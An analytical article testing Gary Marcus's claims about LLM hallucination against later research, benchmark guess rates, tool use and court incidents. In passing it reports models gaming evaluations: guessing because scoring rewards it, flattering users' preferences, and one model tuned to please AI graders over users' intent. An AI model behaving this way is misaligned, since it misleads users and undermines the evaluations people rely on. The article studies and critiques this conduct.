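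In *Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection* (2026), Jason Collins traced this attitude to Marcus's 2008 book *Kluge*. In it, Marcus called the human mind a clumsy piece of engineering and compared its memory unfavourably with a computer's, which can store each item at an address and retrieve it directly. Collins objected that Marcus ignored the drawbacks of perfect memory. He argued that a system that only memorizes cannot generalize, and that learning may entail some errors. He cited a 1993 experiment in which a network with restricted memory learned basic rules of grammar that a network with full memory missed. He concluded that one should judge defects in both minds and machines against realistic alternatives.

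That is the right test for most practical purposes, but it doesn't always favour the model. A newspaper choosing who drafts its obituaries would compare an LLM with a reporter who can phone the family, not with an average person working from memory. It would also care how easily an editor could catch the mistakes. The linguist Emily Bender told O'Brien that as models improve, their remaining errors will probably fall in more obscure places, where readers are less likely to notice them. A low error rate can therefore do more harm than it seems to if it leads people to stop checking.

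### Models guess because guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech offered an explanation of hallucination that partly supports both sides. They argue that errors arise in pretraining, when a base model learns to match the patterns in a huge body of text, and often survive post-training, when developers turn it into a model that answers questions.

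They start from the observation that producing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. Suppose someone used a base model as a classifier, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The researchers prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

The misclassification rate is how often that classifier is wrong on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. For a birthday, the ratio in brackets is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, since if a model's probabilities were systematically too high or too low, rescaling them would improve its training score.

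A model can learn to classify spellings well because spelling follows rules, but birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing a million of them doesn't help with the next. For facts like these, the researchers use an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings were of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to an unseen species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem lowers this bound slightly, to about 19% for a well-calibrated model with a billion training examples and 364 wrong dates per person.

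How often a model hallucinates matters more than whether it ever does. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which gave an earlier version of the bound, noted that any model giving every possible string some probability will sometimes produce a false one. That could mean once in a billion answers. *Innovation* (2026) makes the same distinction, stating that a calibrated model must hallucinate if enough of the facts are missing from its training text, and that its hallucination rate is then roughly the missing share.

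Post-training could in principle teach the model to abstain on those birthdays. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is 60% sure of an answer averages 0.6 points by guessing and gets nothing by abstaining. If a wrong answer lost 3 points, the same guess would average 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, and guessing would score better than abstaining only above 75% confidence. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular evaluations they examined gave no credit for abstaining. They propose that tests state the penalty in the instructions. Vempala (2025), in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, added that post-training which treats "I don't know" like an error destroys the calibration that pretraining produced.

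Two of OpenAI's models show how much abstention matters. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Of the questions it didn't get right, o4-mini answered 99% wrongly instead of abstaining, while the newer model's guess rate, measured the same way, was 33%. A scoreboard that counted only right answers would have ranked o4-mini higher.

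Part of this supports Marcus, who had said that the statistical process behind LLMs would make some errors even with perfect data, as the theorem assumes. The theorem also gives a reason why a larger network would not help with a fact that its training text never mentions. But it doesn't explain his favourite case, an error about Harry Shearer's nationality. The training text must have mentioned that nationality many times, and Kalai and colleagues write that LLMs seldom err on facts that come up often.

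Other parts of the paper by Kalai and colleagues weaken Marcus's case. The proof does not depend on next-word prediction or on any particular kind of network, so it would apply equally to a neurosymbolic system trained to match the same text. OpenAI also rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's answers about its own confidence, and the activity inside its network, help to predict whether it is right. Training can use these signals, though they are imperfect. This bears on Marcus's argument that telling an LLM not to hallucinate is useless if it can't judge whether it is doing so.

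The researchers also point out that a system that never hallucinates is easy to build. It needs only a database of questions and answers, a calculator, and a rule to reply "I don't know" to everything else. Marcus could fairly note that this system consists of explicit records and rules, but it would also be useless for nearly everything people ask of an LLM.

### Models can look things up

Marcus has written that LLMs "NEVER fact-check". That is true of an LLM on its own but not of many products built on LLMs. In a typical one, the model writes a search query, an ordinary program runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model then writes an answer that can draw on them. It may also search again to test a doubtful claim or run code to check a calculation. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026),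 the version of their paper published in Nature, lists such tools among the effective remedies but notes that hallucination persists in the best models.

Access to a search engine does not ensure that a model checks its answers. The model has to search when it is unsure, find the right page and then follow it, and Google's AI Overviews failed at this with Shearer. Even with search, tests that give no credit for abstaining reward a model for inventing an answer when it finds nothing.

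Marcus regards the spread of such tools as a victory for neurosymbolic AI. His claim is stronger than his critics usually allow, because he said what would vindicate him before companies did it. In 2022 he praised Jurassic-X, a system from the company AI21 that joined a language model to symbolic tools. He also wrote that year that he would feel "particularly vindicated" if the field began connecting LLMs to tools for storing, retrieving and comparing propositions.

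If a neural network with a calculator counts as "neurosymbolic", it is hard to think of a serious product that would count against Marcus. He saw the same weakness in Alexander's forecasts, objecting that "deep-learning based" was so vague that it could include a hybrid in which deep learning was one mechanism among a dozen. With terms this broad, both sides can cite the same system as support.

In the discussion that Frontpage copied, one commenter argued that an LLM working with code, search and automatic checks is exactly the hybrid Marcus wants, and that he has been slow to recognize it. But the commenter gave the LLM most of the credit, since older systems built from hand-written rules had never done anything comparable. Another replied that developers add these tools because LLMs go wrong without them. Both can be right, because the tools supply exact records and calculations, while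 the network infers what the user wants and which tool to use. The network learns much of that through training.

Web search also doesn't provide the separate record for each individual that Marcus proposed in 2001. A search engine returns pages of prose, and the network still has to determine which Harry Shearer they describe and whether they are accurate. Running code is closer to his idea, because the interpreter follows explicit rules and gives the same result each time, but it can't check whether the model wrote the right program.

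## What do measurements of later models show?

### What a hallucination rate counts

Marcus never said how often a model would have to hallucinate for him to call it common, and the rates that testers have published since are hard to compare. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's announcement ended up giving the model a hallucination rate of 2%. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that runs its own tests, put the rate at 51%. Both figures could be correct, because testers use "hallucination rate" to mean several different things.

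Some measurements give the share of a model's claims, or of its whole answers, that contain something false. The result depends heavily on the questions, since a model usually makes fewer errors about famous people than about obscure ones.

Other tests have the model summarize a document and count the statements that the document doesn't support. These rates can be very low. *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate*, published by The Day After AI, reported that one of Google's models scored 0.7% in October 2025 on a leaderboard kept by the company Vectara. But a summary can pass such a test and still be false if the document is false. In December 2024 Google's AI Overviews gave a release date for *Encanto 2*, a film that did not exist. The software developer Simon Willison got the same result and traced it to a wiki where fans post sequels they have made up, so the summary could have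 passed a test that only compared it with its source.

Artificial Analysis uses the guess rate:

guess rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + abstentions)

(The firm also counts partly correct answers in the denominator, which lowers the rate a little.) The guess rate covers only questions that a model doesn't answer correctly, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. Suppose a model faces 100 questions and knows the answers to 50. With a guess rate of 59%, it will answer 29.5 of the other 50 falsely, on average. A model with the same guess rate that knows 80 answers will give 11.8 false ones. With a guess rate of 4%, a model that knows 50 will give 2. Users notice the share of the answers they receive that are false, which is 37%, 13% and 4% in these three cases.

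### From o3 to GPT-6

The 2025 measurement that most helps Marcus's case came from OpenAI. In April, the company published a system card, a report on a model's tests and risks, for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. It had tested them on PersonQA, a set of questions about people that it designed to elicit hallucinations. The older o1 answered 47% of the questions correctly and hallucinated on 16%. Its successor, o3, answered 59% correctly but hallucinated on 33%, about twice as often.

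OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more true ones and more false ones. The figures fit this. If both percentages are shares of all the questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers per hundred than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. It gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to 8 questions per hundred, against 37 for o1. Its guess rate would then be about 80%, against 30% for o1. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) describes another of OpenAI's tests, in which o3 answered 86.7% of questions about images that had been deleted.

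This result shows that a model with more knowledge can also hallucinate more. But it is a poor test of scaling, because o1 and o3 differed in more than size and OpenAI said it didn't know the cause. The same system card contains some evidence that size helps. The small o4-mini answered 36% of the questions correctly and hallucinated on 48%, and OpenAI had expected it to do worse because smaller models have less knowledge of the world. Willison found the doubled hallucination rate interesting but doubted that it deserved dozens of headlines, since OpenAI had released few details of the test.

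The rise did not last, as OpenAI found fewer hallucinations in GPT-5 that August. The SimpleQA results for the small GPT-5 model suggest that the improvement came largely from the model declining to answer more often.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra show a further fall in hallucination rates, but the size of the fall is uncertain. Fortune compared archived copies of the announcement and found that OpenAI first gave rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which implies a cut of about two-thirds. About three hours later the figures were 2% and 9.4%, which implies a cut of nearly four-fifths, and OpenAI went on changing them. OpenAI said it had made corrections so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform.

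Artificial Analysis also measured a large improvement, though from a far worse starting point. The new model guessed on 51% of the questions it couldn't answer, down from 92% for its predecessor, while accuracy rose only modestly. The predecessor had hardly learned to admit ignorance, despite what GPT-5 had achieved on SimpleQA a year earlier.

### The spread among leading models

The Artificial Analysis test, AA-Omniscience, consists of factual questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Its main result is a net score, right answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions, with no penalty for abstaining. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero when the firm introduced the test in November 2025. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13.

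By late 2026 the top score was 54, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The two scores come from different versions of the test, but the later version should be harder because the firm had removed questions that most models could already answer. The firm also keeps some questions private. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average. This partly answers the worry Marcus raised in the Senate that a model might score well only because it had memorized the test.

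Guess rates vary widely between the leading models. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The rate was about 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had introduced four weeks before Carbon. GPT-6 Astra's earlier rate was 51%, but it can't be compared directly with GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% because Artificial Analysis changed the questions in between.

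The approximate results below, per 100 questions, are derived from the published scores for three of the models. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, had the highest accuracy on the test at the time.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |

Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers and also the most false ones. Which model is best therefore depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 is best. If each wrong answer cancels out three right ones, Carbon scores about 45 points and Fable 5.1 scores 2.

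The models with the most knowledge have the highest guess rates here, so scale alone doesn't determine how often a model makes things up. The difference probably comes from how the companies train their models to respond when they are unsure. GPT-6 Astra is further evidence of this, since its guess rate fell far more than its knowledge grew. So is a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B, which had the lowest guess rate of all, 1%, on the earlier version of the test, according to Artificial Analysis. Its score shows that a low guess rate doesn't require a large network, though a model can achieve such a score by declining nearly every question.

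The inference is indirect, because the companies disclose neither the sizes of their leading models nor exactly how they train them. Scale also still affects the number of errors, since a model that can answer more questions correctly has fewer chances to guess. But the spread does rule out a fixed rate of guessing common to all large language models. Carbon gives neither a right nor a wrong answer to 37 of every 100 questions, which is a real drawback for a user who wanted an answer, but it gives fewer than a quarter as many false answers as Fable 5.1.

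### Which failures went away

Factual quizzes cover only one kind of failure. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, examined many more, including several of the kind Marcus likes to cite. The two Stanford researchers repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about LLMs, using 20 models that eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to show how the size of the effect changed with model release date. They classed a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by September 2026.

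By that standard, 22 of the 50 findings (44%) had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger. The expired findings were mostly simple failures of ability, such as miscounting letters or losing track of a fact in the middle of a long text. The three that grew stronger included a tendency to praise whatever the user seems to prefer. In a Russian report on the study, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, Губайловский (2026) adds that about 60% of the weaknesses were still visible in new models two years after publication. This fits the main result, because a weakened effect is still visible.

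Invented references are among Marcus's examples of hallucination, and one finding about how common they are is now out of date. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews, tried to find every work it cited, and found that 55% of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented citations, although some other models still did. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) interpreted their results as showing that leading models invent citations at a rate at or close to zero, but insisted that any rate above zero is too high.

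The findings that only weakened are more favourable to Marcus. They include hallucination in specialist fields, the invention of nonexistent software packages, and the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned that A is B fails to infer that B is A. One would expect this failure from a system without separate records, since a database can usually be searched in either direction. Even so, the reversal curse has been shrinking in models that are still neural networks.

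A weakness of the study is that developers may have trained their models on the prompts published in famous papers, in which case a finding could stop holding for newer models without any wider improvement. This is less of a concern for the literature reviews, where a model has to produce a list of real works instead of repeating one known answer.

Web search doesn't eliminate the remaining errors. A Taiwanese column, *AI幻覺問題真的解決了嗎* ("Has the AI hallucination problem really been solved?"; 張, 2026), cites a February 2026 study in which the best model still hallucinated 30.2% of the time on average with web search on. The column doesn't name the study or give its questions, so the figure is weak evidence about everyday use. The model could have done this badly on difficult questions even if it rarely erred on ordinary ones.

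### In court and in print

Marcus often points to lawyers who file briefs citing cases that do not exist, and the number of known examples has risen quickly. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of legal decisions confirming that someone submitted material an AI system made up. It listed 116 cases from 12 countries when Willison first wrote about it in May 2025, and 168 by early July. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported that a public tracker had reached 1,598 cases in the United States alone by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year before. In one case, the court imposed more than $110,000 in sanctions on lawyers who had cited 15 nonexistent cases. (The 4.2% in Voss's title conflicts with the 11% that Artificial Analysis itself gives for Carbon.) By October, Hetzscholdt put the number of cases with sanctions at over 2,000.

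*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and found a sharp rise in references to nonexistent works after researchers took up LLMs. A conservative estimate was 146,932 such references in 2025 alone. The problem was worst in fields that had adopted AI quickly and in papers whose wording suggested an LLM had helped write them. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of the false references.

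These counts look hard to reconcile with Queen and Zou's finding that the newest models rarely invent references. But a count of incidents depends on how much people use the models as well as on how often the models err:

known incidents = uses × error rate × share that someone catches and reports

If lawyers used LLMs ten times as much and the error rate fell by three-quarters, they would still receive two and a half times as many invented cases. Judges and opposing lawyers probably also catch a larger share of these cases now that they know what to look for. Nobody can tell from the court figures whether the error rate rose or fell unless they also know how many briefs people draft with an LLM.

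The incidents also involve older and cheaper models. Courts take time to rule, and a filing from 2025 can't have been written with a model from late 2026. Riana Pfefferkorn, who analysed Charlotin's database for Stanford Law School, found that people representing themselves accounted for most of the American cases. She wasn't surprised that people who can't afford a lawyer depend on free or low-cost AI tools.

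The counts do show how much harm a modest error rate can do when nobody checks the output. In May 2026 the New York Times corrected an article that attributed a remark to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre. An AI tool had summarized his views and presented the summary as a quotation, and the reporter had not compared it with the speech, which would have been easy to do. Deloitte admitted that it had used generative AI for a report to the Australian government, and agreed to refund part of the A$440,000 it had been paid. The report had errors in its citations, which would also have been easy to check.

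### A wall in 2022?

Results from 2026 make it hard to defend Marcus's broader suggestion, in his Nautilus essay, that deep learning was nearing diminishing returns. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and that it has already helped to solve long-standing open problems. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that the model scored 53 on the firm's general index of ability, 23 points above the last comparable Google model, released more than seven months earlier. Artificial Analysis attributed part of the gain to fewer hallucinations.

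OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to years of work on reinforcement learning and alignment as well as pretraining, so these results can't show what size alone would have achieved. But Marcus's title referred to deep learning in general, and the field has advanced well past the point where he thought it was hitting a wall.

The mathematics also shows how a model can excel at one task and be unreliable at another. A program can check the answer to a FrontierMath problem, so developers can reward a model millions of times for solving similar problems. Checking also helps when someone uses the model. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 5% chance of being correct and a proof checker rejects every wrong one. After 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. Without the checker, the user would have about 95 wrong proofs and no easy way to find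 the correct ones.

An impressive proof is weak evidence that the same model can be trusted to write an accurate obituary. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second to Claude Fable 5.2 in factual knowledge on AA-Omniscience and led a test of scientific research work, but it guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that it could solve extremely hard problems but then struggled to work out what the user wanted. He also thought it was very good at producing whatever an AI grader would rate highly, even if that was not what the user meant.

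A check helps only with the faults it is designed to find. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of a legal-work test built by the company Harvey, and it now compares everything a model produces with the source documents. Work that meets every other requirement but contains a material hallucination gets no credit.
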